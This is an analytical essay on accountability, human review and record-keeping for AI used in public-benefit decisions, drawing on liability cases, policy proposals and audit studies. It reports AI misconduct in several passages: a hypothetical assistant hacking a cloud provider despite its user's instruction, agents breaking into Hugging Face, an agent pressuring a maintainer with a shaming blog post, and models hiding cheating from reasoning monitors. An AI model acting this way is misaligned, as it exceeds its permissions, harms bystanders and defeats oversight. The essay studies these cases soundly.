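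Reviewing some files closely and others briefly is hard to reconcile with the ICO's draft guidance on decisions about people, which expects meaningful human involvement in every decision. Two minutes on a routine file may not qualify. In that case, the office could admit that it decides those 800 claims automatically and give the claimants the safeguards for automated decisions, which seems better than calling such a brief check a "review".

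Some problems come from earlier choices that no reviewer of individual cases can correct. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls it the "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to visible outputs when the real choices were about what the system should optimise and which data it should use. Better reviewers would probably not have noticed the roughly 50 extra denials in the earlier comparison, because each might look defensible to the caseworker who signed it. Somebody has to check the totals and the system's objectives before the system goes live.

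The claimant takes part in a review on request, which gives it one advantage over a check before the decision. She can point to her back payment, while a caseworker working alone has to discover it. Colorado's right to review could therefore correct errors that a routine check misses. But it depends on people asking, and those who are ill, busy or unsure of their rights are less likely to do so.

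### Overturn rates and planted errors

The figure offices most often have is the overturn rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. A very low rate may mean that reviewers are approving recommendations without assessing them. Data Protection Report describes the ICO's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition matters because reviewers would also routinely agree with a good system.

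The share of recommendations that caseworkers overturn doesn't show how many of the system's mistakes they miss. Two hypothetical offices each handle 1,000 files and correctly overturn 24 recommendations, so both report an overturn rate of 2.4 per cent. In the first office, the system made 25 mistakes and the caseworkers missed one. In the second, it made 80 and they missed 56. A higher rate wouldn't necessarily mean that caseworkers were catching more mistakes, since they could reach it by rejecting correct recommendations at random.

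Planting errors can show the difference between these offices. Each office takes 50 old files whose correct outcome is beyond dispute, changes the names, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and mixes them into the month's work. Caseworkers know that such tests happen but not which files are tests. If the northern caseworkers catch 48 of the 50 errors and the southern ones catch 15, the quality of review differs greatly between the offices even though their overturn rates are the same.

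The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors exist:

real errors ≈ real errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught

At the southern office, the estimate is 24 ÷ 0.30 = 80 real errors. With only fifty planted files, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 per cent, which would put the number of real errors between about 55 and 126. Repeating the test for several months would narrow the range. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the office should copy the kinds of mistake the system makes. Reviewers have to open the file to notice that a recommendation ignores a back payment noted there, so planting that error tests their review much better than adding an extra zero to an income figure.

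The office should also plant old files with correct recommendations, to see how often caseworkers overturn them. It must also make sure no test letter reaches a real person. To look for discrimination, it could give different caseworkers copies of the same file that differ only in the claimant's nationality and compare the results over many pairs, since a single planted error can't reveal a pattern.

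Airport security offers a precedent for testing reviewers with planted errors. Screening software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows the screener whether she caught them. Frequent tests may also help reviewers stay alert. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search pictures of luggage for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. If caseworkers behave similarly, they will catch a smaller share of the system's errors as it improves and errors become rarer. Regularly planting errors could partly offset this.

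If every caseworker catches about 30 per cent, the more likely causes are the two-minute limit and the way the screen presents the recommendation, so managers shouldn't use the results to rank caseworkers. The office can change the limit and the screen, then run the test again. If the catch rate still doesn't rise, the office should stop describing use C as assistance and tell claimants that the system is in effect deciding their claims.

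## Who answers when an AI system causes harm

A claimant who learns that software decided her claim still needs to know who will correct a mistake. The best-known ruling on this question came from a Canadian small-claims tribunal, in a dispute over an airline's chatbot.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, travellers could buy a ticket first and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The same answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets in both directions and applied within a week, but the airline refused to refund the difference. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

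In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "remarkable". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline also pointed to its contract terms but never produced them. Rivers ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

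The ruling is narrow. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, so Rivers did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough. A company with thorough test records might have had a better defence. The facts were also unusually simple, since Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer and was dealing with one company.

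### Several companies behind one agent

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 members of the country's legal community, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, what happens when an agent depends on several companies. Its discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026) lists the parties and what each controls. The last column below applies the list to the invented benefits office, where the system in use D ignored a note about a back payment and so refused a claim.

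| Party | What it controls | How it might have caused the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, limits on unsafe output | The model tends to skip notes |
| Tool provider | The software the agent calls, and access to it | The file reader drops attachments |
| Platform provider | Terms of use and security of the platform for building agents | The platform lost one of the builder's instructions |
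| System provider | The agent's design, instructions and approval features | The instructions mention only the earnings table |
| Deployer (the office) | The task, permissions, data and oversight | Managers classed claims with one-off payments as routine |
| End user (staff) | Prompts, monitoring, approvals | Someone ignored a warning |
| Third party (the claimant) | Little, beyond challenging the decision | None, if her form was accurate |

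In this chain, the developer can retrain the model but has probably never heard of the benefits office, while the office knows its claims but cannot retrain the model.

IMDA's group tested the law on an invented case. Alice asks a commercial assistant to sign her up at midnight for a popular class. She has told it to check with her before any high-impact step. The cloud service that holds her details is down for maintenance. The assistant notes in its written reasoning that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up, then hacks into the cloud provider's servers. The hack exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

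Contract law does little for these customers, because they have no contract with Alice or with the company that sold her the assistant. To win a negligence claim, they would have to show that a particular party owed them a duty of care, fell below the proper standard and caused a foreseeable type of harm. A court might hesitate to say that the assistant's maker owes a duty to everyone in the world. The cause could lie in the model's training, the system's design or Alice's prompt, and the assistant's written reasoning may not accurately record why it acted. Every party may also have taken reasonable care, in which case the victims bear the loss themselves.

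Strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, would spare victims most of the difficulty of proving their case. One company could compensate them first and then recover shares from the others. IMDA's group disagreed about whether strict liability suits AI agents. Some members feared that it would treat careful and careless developers alike and expose firms to unlimited claims. Others replied that even a careful developer releases its agent knowing that agents are unpredictable. Possible compromises include capping damages, limiting strict liability to high-risk uses, or presuming fault unless the company disproves it. Most of the group thought that existing common law could deal with many cases, although claimants would struggle to prove them.

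### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only as far as they can predict and control it, and that nobody can fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning. Alice's case seems to fit, because she told the agent to ask first and it did not.

A Singapore case described by IMDA shows how courts might run into the gap. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), one firm's trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate because of a fault at the exchange. The exchange wanted to reverse the trades, which it could do only if the other side had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program, found no such knowledge and upheld the trades. This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but the programmer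 of an agent that chooses its own steps may never have considered the step in dispute.

The opposite failure is Elish's moral crumple zone, where someone with little control is blamed. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some of the blame because she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had decided to put one operator in the car instead of two and had switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking while the computer drove.

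A caseworker who has five minutes to do an hour's reading is in a similar position. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware proposes a remedy in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*: "accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake".

Schmitz and Bryson's point that such gaps are design choices is also a reply to Matthias, and some members of IMDA's group argued similarly. People in the industry know that agents do unexpected things, and somebody chose to give this agent a web browser and let it work overnight. Whoever made that choice could be taken to have accepted the risk. Courts already make employers pay for some wrongs they neither ordered nor expected. The European Union's revised product liability rules will also cover defects in AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

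This reply works for compensation, since a legislature can always decide who pays, but it works less well for blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having done anything wrong, and a law that makes a developer pay for harm caused by Alice's agent does not show that the developer deserves blame. A claimant who wants her benefit back may not care about the difference, but Herzberg's family might. The reply also needs limits, because if knowing that agents are unpredictable were enough for liability, every party in the table could be liable for everything, and they would again have to argue over each party's share.

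### Named owners, registers and legal persons

One way to assign the duty is to put a person's name on every agent. Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make told ITPro that "if nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running". In Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist similarly proposes a publicly named "human-of-record" who would authorise what an agent may do, to whom and with what data, and would have the right to switch it off. This person would remain answerable even if the agent exceeded its permissions.

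It is easy to name a person to answer for an AI system, and a claimant can use that name immediately. But if the benefits office names a junior official who cannot suspend the system, it has only chosen in advance who will take the blame. The named person may also be unable to pay, so her employer should cover the cost. Her job should be to explain the decision and get it corrected.

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider two other arrangements. The first would require anyone whose agent makes contracts or transactions to register it to an identified person or organisation that is accountable for everything it does. They point out that few legal systems make people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent. The second would apply the rules for human agents, which limit an employer's liability to acts within the agent's authority, but it is hard to say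 what lies outside an instruction such as "go make $1 million".

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registration design from an August workshop. Each agent would carry an identifier that works like a car's number plate. A shop dealing with the agent could confirm that a registered person is responsible for it without learning who that person is. If the agent caused harm, a neutral registry would disclose the name through legal process. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar system that would also automatically check each governed action against the agent's legal terms before the action goes ahead. US Senator Mark Warner wants a federal register of trusted agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026).

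It is hard to keep a register of AI agents, because an agent can split into copies, merge with others or exist for a fraction of a second. *How to Count AIs* therefore treats "Which AI did it?" as the first question to settle before anyone can be held accountable. This matters less for the benefits office, where every copy of the system works for the same employer, so a claimant doesn't need to know which one refused her.

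Hadfield and Koh's other option is legal personhood with assets that a court could seize, much like the deposits that Leibo and colleagues propose. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run and publicly disclosed people own. Hadfield and colleagues report similar proposals in Delaware and in Argentina, where President Javier Milei has put one to Congress. They share Sharkey's fear that people could use personhood to shed liability, and they doubt that accountability requires personhood. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* tries to guard against this use of personhood. Owners would get limited liability as a reward for registering an agent, but courts could disregard the limit as a backstop.

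### The law of dogs

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a model by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, that sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether someone can answer for them. They take the model from medieval English law on dogs, foxes and wolves.

| | Someone can answer for it | No one can |
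|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

Under Weinstock's proposal, owners would answer for harm their AI agents cause, and high-risk agents ("pit bulls") would be regulated more closely than low-risk ones ("Pomeranians"). The law would largely tolerate low-risk agents without owners ("foxes"), while regulators would keep high-risk ownerless agents ("wolves") away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also wants high-risk agents to carry digital "dog tags" that record their owner, permissions and capabilities. If nobody can trace an agent to a person, the law could treat it like a corporation, and an industry insurance pool or a government fund could compensate its victims.

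These categories are easy to remember, and they direct most attention to systems without owners. But unlike a dog's breed, a model's risk can change. The office's model became far more dangerous when someone gave it permission to stop payments, so a regulator would have to classify each use of a model and check again whenever its permissions changed. Whether a risk seems low also depends on who bears it. New York's MyCity, the city chatbot in the table, told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which would have been a significant harm to a waiter whose employer believed it.

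### A bill in Congress and the small print

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and models. On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its main provisions:

- Existing hacking law would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" damage or loss by hacking.
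- Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards.
- The federal attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop offences.

American hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, as the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The bill would make it easier to hold such companies liable. Its treatment of developers resembles an old common-law rule, under which an owner who knew that a dog was dangerous was liable for its bite without further proof of carelessness. The bill is more lenient because reasonable safeguards would protect the developer from liability.

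In MeriTalk's summary, "recklessly" describes the agent, and it is unclear how anyone would prove that software was reckless. Hawley has written about users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", and a court could assess a user's recklessness much more easily. The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI. The bill covers only hacking, so even if it passes, it would not help someone who was wrongly refused a benefit by an AI system.

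Providers, meanwhile, are using contracts to shift liability to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain would do the same until the end user, who has the least power to negotiate, bore all the risk.

A term like this settles how the provider and the benefits office divide the cost of a claim. The claimant never agreed to it, so it does not by itself remove any claim she has against either. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed a job applicant to argue that the supplier of an AI hiring system was liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. The court has not finally decided whether the supplier is liable, but the case shows that a supplier cannot count on its customers to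 bear the liability for every claim.

### An attack by an agent with an anonymous operator

Early in 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Matplotlib programming library, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent built with the OpenClaw platform. According to Truthdig, the agent then researched him and tried to shame him into accepting the code by publishing a blog post that portrayed his routine review as prejudice. The agent's operator later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight.

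The operator's excuse is much like Air Canada's, but Moffatt knew whom to sue. In the United States, Shambaugh could in principle have sued an unnamed defendant and asked a court to order the companies hosting the agent's accounts to reveal who ran it. Few volunteers would spend that much time and money on a lawsuit over a blog post.

A rule that every agent must have a named owner would have helped only if someone had enforced it. An employer can refuse to run an agent without a named owner, but this operator seems to have answered to no one, so the code platform or the blog host would have had to refuse the agent access.

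Registration could have worked better, because it would have let Shambaugh find the operator without requiring the operator to publish a name. But Hadfield and colleagues would let people skip the identity check when little is at stake. Proposing a code change looks about as risky as a cash purchase, so Matplotlib's maintainers might not have asked for an identifier. It would have been better to check when the agent opened an account that allowed it to publish.

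Personhood alone would have let Shambaugh sue the AI blogger, but it had no money to pay damages. An article summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) tests five areas of liability law and finds that each fails when nobody can identify a developer or deployer. The article concludes that personhood alone supplies "a caption without a representative, assets, or a mechanism for cessation", where the caption is the name at the top of a lawsuit. An A-corp would have worked better, mostly because its owners would have had to identify themselves.

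Under the Berkman Klein scheme, the agent looked ownerless, like a fox, but it was really a dog whose owner had removed the tag. An insurance pool might have compensated Shambaugh, but nobody would have had to explain or withdraw the post. The AI Agent Accountability Act would probably not have applied, because the agent attacked Shambaugh in a post and did not hack anything.

Registration backed by the platforms is therefore the best option, although it only identifies the operator. A court would still have to decide whether the operator was careless in letting an agent post about real people without supervision.

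### One wrongful refusal under use D

The benefits office has the opposite problem from Shambaugh's, because everyone can find the office but it may be unclear who inside it is responsible. Suppose the system in use D refuses the claim with the back payment, no caseworker reads the file, and the claimant appeals.

The explanation should come from the official responsible for deciding which claims count as routine, and the refusal letter should name her. Unlike the clerk who forwards the appeal, she chose to let the system handle files with one-off payments, or at least could have stopped it. She will need the provider's help, so the contract should require the provider to answer her questions.

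The tribunal can overturn the refusal, and the official should be able to do so sooner. She can also have a caseworker handle every later claim that involves a one-off payment. The provider can improve the model but has no authority to grant benefits.

The office pays the €3,000 it owes. Unlike Moffatt, the claimant does not have to show that anyone was careless to get this money, because the tribunal only decides whether she qualified. If the delay also cost her €200 in late-rent charges, she may have to prove negligence to recover them, depending on the country's law. The office's contract with the provider determines whether it can pass on any of this cost, and under a "solely responsible" clause it probably cannot.

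Paying those who appeal gives the office little reason to prevent the next mistake, since it owed the €3,000 all along. Suppose that the same error costs three claimants €3,000 each, that only one of them appeals, and that the appeal costs the office €600 in staff time and compensation:

benefit the office keeps from the two who do not appeal: 2 × €3,000 = €6,000

office's net gain from the error: €6,000 − €600 = €5,400

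An office that loses one appeal still saves money if it doesn't pay the other claimants its system wrongly refused. A duty to correct mistakes therefore has to cover people who never complained. Once a tribunal has found the error, the official should have to search the system's other refusals for overlooked back payments and pay those claimants without waiting for them to appeal.

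## Whether an AI system's part in a decision can be checked afterwards

An official who has to find every claimant with an overlooked back payment can search only what the office kept. If it stored nothing but the refusal letters, she can't tell which refusals rested on a misread March figure. People who call a system "auditable" may mean any of three things:

- a record of the decision exists;
- the record is true and complete;
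- someone independent can use the record to change something.

Checking an AI system's part in a decision afterwards depends on whether a record exists, whether it is accurate and complete, and whether claimants, tribunals or auditors may see it. Existence is the easiest of the three to require by law, but on its own it is the least useful to a claimant, because the record may leave out much of what happened or the claimant may not be allowed to see it.

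### Reconstructing one refused claim

Suppose that in use C, at 10:12 on 14 April, the system recommends refusing a claim because the claimant's March earnings are too high. A caseworker confirms the refusal, the claimant appeals, and the tribunal hears the case in November. The office needs nine kinds of record to reconstruct what happened.

| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|
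| System version | Whether the model that made the recommendation is the one the office uses now |
| Inputs | Whether the system received the note about the back payment |
| Instructions | Whether the office had told the system to look only at monthly totals |
| Output | What the caseworker saw on her screen |
| Actions taken | Whether the system did anything else, such as requesting payroll data |
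| Reviewer | Whom the tribunal should question, and whether she could have disagreed |
| Time spent | Whether she had time to read the file |
| Reasons | Why she agreed with the recommendation |
| Final decision | What the office decided, and whether it followed the system |

In November the office traces the decision back through its records. The caseworker's reasons repeat the recommendation almost word for word. She confirmed it at 10:14, and the document viewer has no record of her opening the file. The input log shows that the system received only 40 of the file's 41 pages, and the note was on page 41. The fault began in the software that feeds files to the model, so retraining the model would not have fixed it.

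If all 41 pages had been in the log, the office would have had to suspect the model or its instructions instead. Without an input log, it could not have told these causes apart.

Staff can then test the explanation by rerunning the same version. If it recommends refusal in all 20 runs on the 40 pages, but in only two of 20 once they add page 41, that is good evidence that the missing page caused the recommendation. They need repeated runs because a language model can give different answers to the same input. They also need the April version, which the provider may have withdrawn by November, so the contract should guarantee access to it for as long as claimants can appeal.

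The time record shows that the caseworker did not read the 41 pages, because she spent only two minutes on them. A longer time, such as fifteen minutes, would not be enough to show that she had read them.

### Whether the record is true and complete

A log of an AI system's actions is more trustworthy if separate software writes it than if the system writes it itself. Even then, the software may record the wrong party. For example, if the system sends letters through a caseworker's login, the software may record the caseworker as the sender.

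Someone may also change a log later. One safeguard is to compute a short code, called a hash, from each entry together with the code of the entry before it. If anyone edits the April entry, its code and every later code stop matching. The office could still recompute those codes, so an outsider such as the tribunal should hold a copy of the latest one. This method reveals later changes, but it can't reveal that the software wrote a false entry or never logged an event.

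Comparing the decision log with an independent record is a better test of whether the log is complete. If the mail server sent 1,000 decision letters in April and the log has 985 entries, the office has to account for the other 15.

An accurate log can also preserve someone else's mistake. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bureaucratic Silences*, a study of the Canadian government's AI register, that case files and inspection notes contain earlier officials' interpretations. If a payroll clerk entered the back payment as ordinary wages, the input log will reproduce the error, and only someone who checks sources outside the log will find it.

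### A model's stated reasons

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer. This text is weak evidence of why a model produced its output, though an office might be inclined to record it as the reasons for a decision.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint towards one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39 per cent. If a model used for benefits decisions disclosed influences as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and an irrelevant detail such as a claimant's postcode changed 100 of its recommendations, its written reasoning would omit the postcode in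 about 75 of them.

Training can make the problem worse. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat on coding tasks, it learned to cheat without writing them down. A provider that trains a model to give acceptable-looking reasons could unintentionally produce the same effect.

Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide what they were doing on tasks hard enough to require step-by-step work. An agent that spends an hour tracing payments through several accounts may therefore leave a useful record of its reasoning, while a model that scores a short claim can reach its answer without writing one. Such records may not stay readable, since OpenAI stated in September 2026 that the reasoning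 of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor.

The office should still keep the text, because staff can use it to decide what to test on an altered copy of the file. If the reasoning mentions only income, for example, they can change the postcode and see whether the result changes.

### Records divided among several agents

Identifiers let an investigator connect a record with the system that made it. An identifier may name a model version, the office's own installation with its permissions, or a single run on one claim. The model version is enough to check whether a known fault affected a decision, but reconstructing the decision requires the run's identifier. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving identifiers to individual instances of an AI system, such as one user's session with a chatbot.

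Suppose the office's system uses one company's agent to read the file, another's to fetch payroll data and a third's to check for fraud, all on a platform that a fourth company runs. Each company keeps its own log. The payroll company receives 20 requests a minute from different offices, and its clock may differ from the benefits office's by up to 30 seconds in either direction. An investigator who matches the two logs by time alone must therefore search a one-minute window, which contains about 20 requests that could be the one about this claimant.

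The remedy is to give the claim one number and have every agent pass it on. Web engineers already trace requests through several services this way. It fails if one company drops the number, or deletes its log after a month, or refuses to disclose the log. Small gaps also add up. If the office and the four companies each keep 95 per cent of their records, and the gaps are unrelated, the share of claims with a complete trail is:

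0.95⁵ ≈ 77 per cent

When agents leave a shared store of messages, outsiders can learn a great deal from it. In August 2026, METR used stored messages to reconstruct what many of OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face attack.

*Pramana* (2026) proposes that agents attach evidence to each statement they make, recording what they stated and the source they checked it against. Nobody would then have to rebuild the record from logs. This would help with an invented earnings figure, which would have no source. It would help less with the refused claim, because the March figure was correct and matched its source, and agents can't attach evidence to something they left out.

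In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) want people to specify and record each agent's objectives, so that others can trace its actions to a person. In the benefits office, this would mean recording who decided that the fraud checker should flag sudden rises in income. Without that record, an investigator could follow a claim through all five logs and still not learn who chose the rule that flagged it.

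### What the law requires offices to keep

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. These include the period of each use and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for systems used in benefit claims, so their providers have to work out what a useful log would contain.

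Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Providers have a similar duty for the logs they control. After this year's amendments, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses such as benefit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts.

Six months would be too short for the refused claim, because an office that deleted its April logs in mid-October would have nothing to show the tribunal in November. The claimant could argue that a period "appropriate" to a benefits system has to outlast the appeal, but it would be safer for the office to suspend deletion whenever someone appeals.

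Colorado's period is longer. From January 2027, the Colorado General Assembly requires records to be kept for at least three years, counted from the consequential decision for deployers and from the records' creation for developers. The duty covers only records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". The deployer's records "may include" version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of changes made to reduce harm. The record-keeping provisions don't list the file as the system received it, the output or the reviewer's time, so an office could keep its records for three years and still be unable to reconstruct a particular refusal. But an office will need some record of the individual case if it wants to prove that its reviewer considered primary evidence and didn't simply default to the system's output.

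The law also has gaps in who must comply. It treats many insurers as compliant if they fall under an existing insurance statute. Most of the law also doesn't apply to health-care providers and health insurers covered by federal privacy law, except in employment. Someone whose health insurer refuses to pay for treatment may therefore be unable to use the law.

Only the attorney general, not a claimant, can enforce the record-keeping duty. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026), dated 6 May, explains that until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation before he acts. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. The note also reports that in April a federal court ordered him not to start enforcement until he finishes the rules and the court issues a ruling in a lawsuit by the AI company xAI. The three years of records may therefore start accumulating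 before anyone can punish a business for not keeping them.

### New York's bias audits

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits of decision systems. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance:

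women's impact ratio = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80

As a rule of thumb, American regulators suspect discrimination when the ratio is below 0.80. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but not to reach any particular level.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers five months after the law took effect and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no scoring tool, and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. The law covers a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders cannot tell whether a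 missing audit is a violation.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Their results fit the three senses of auditability well, because the audits existed but were often incomplete:

- 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants;
- 86 per cent gave no date on which the employer first used the tool, although the law requires one;
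- without version numbers, it was hard to tell whether a tool had changed between 2023 and 2024;
- some employers and auditors posted the new audit at the old web address, overwriting the earlier one.

About 16 per cent of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some of these reports contained randomly generated scores, which could not show how the tool treated anyone.

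Missing data can change the conclusion. Suppose another 50 people applied in the example above, and nobody recorded their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 if none of them advanced and 90/150 if all of them did. With the men's rate unchanged, the women's impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.20. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.80. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 per cent.

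In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one group had a ratio below 0.80, and the public would probably not have learned of these disparities otherwise. But publishing a disparity does not oblige anyone to change the tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave open whether an auditor examines the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. An audit of the tool alone would miss a recruiter who rejects the people the tool recommends.

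Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller's audit of the city agency responsible covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance website RiskTemplate, reports that state auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Enforcement relied on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software screened them have no reason to complain.

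The city also relies on its own agencies to disclose the AI tools they use, according to a separate state audit described in Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that this year's report documented a record number of tools. That may reflect better reporting or more tools, and the count can't show how many went unreported.

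### Canada's register

In November 2025 the Canadian government published a register of AI systems across its departments. Das and colleagues read all 409 entries. About 86 per cent of the systems serve government staff, and 21 per cent use personal information. For another 24 per cent, the entry doesn't specify what data the system uses.

The register is useful for questions about the government as a whole. It shows, for example, that Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems and that one border-agency tool for flagging high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal data. It is much less useful to someone whose application failed. One system highlights "essential details" for officers who assess applications to hire foreign workers, which is close to use B. A rejected employer would want to know what the system left out and whether the officer read the rest. The entries rarely explain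 how staff learn to interpret a system's output or what they do when it is wrong, and many describe error-prone tasks without mentioning error. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied only the register's entries, so some departments may train staff well without saying so there.

A defender could reply that the register was never meant to handle individual complaints, and that Canada has a separate directive on automated decisions. In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) accept that one document need not do everything, and propose reading all of a government's rules together. They ask who is affected, what harm the government tracks, where a person can complain, and who has authority to correct the decision. A register can help answer the first two questions. A person who wants a decision about her changed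 needs answers to the last two, and she also needs a right she can enforce, which an agency's duty may not give her. North Carolina, for example, directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the document containing that directive says it creates no enforceable right.

American federal rules suggest that requirements to list AI uses last longer than requirements to tell people about them. Gaikwad and colleagues recount that the government required agencies to list their AI uses in 2020, added notice and a right to opt out in 2024, and removed both in 2025 while keeping the lists. The government also kept appeals, but a person who doesn't know that AI took part in a decision may not know what to challenge. In the benefits office, the refusal letter should therefore mention the system and explain how to get the record of the case.

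### What 149 files can show

An auditor doesn't have to wait for appeals. She can draw decisions at random and compare each one with the full file. Suppose 2 per cent of the decisions in a large pool are wrong. Each file she draws then has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and the chance that 149 files include at least one wrong decision is:

1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 95 per cent

The number of files needed hardly depends on how many decisions there are, so 149 would work almost as well for a million decisions as for the 12,000 the office makes in a year. At an hour per file, one person could do the check in about a month.

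Finding no errors would suggest that the error rate is probably below 2 per cent, which still allows for up to about 240 wrong decisions a year. Finding three errors would put the best estimate at 2 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error she sees. If she notices only 70 per cent of them, her chance of finding at least one falls to 88 per cent, and she would need 213 files to bring it back to 95 per cent. Her chance falls further if the scanner dropped the last page before the office stored the file, because the evidence will be missing from her copy too.

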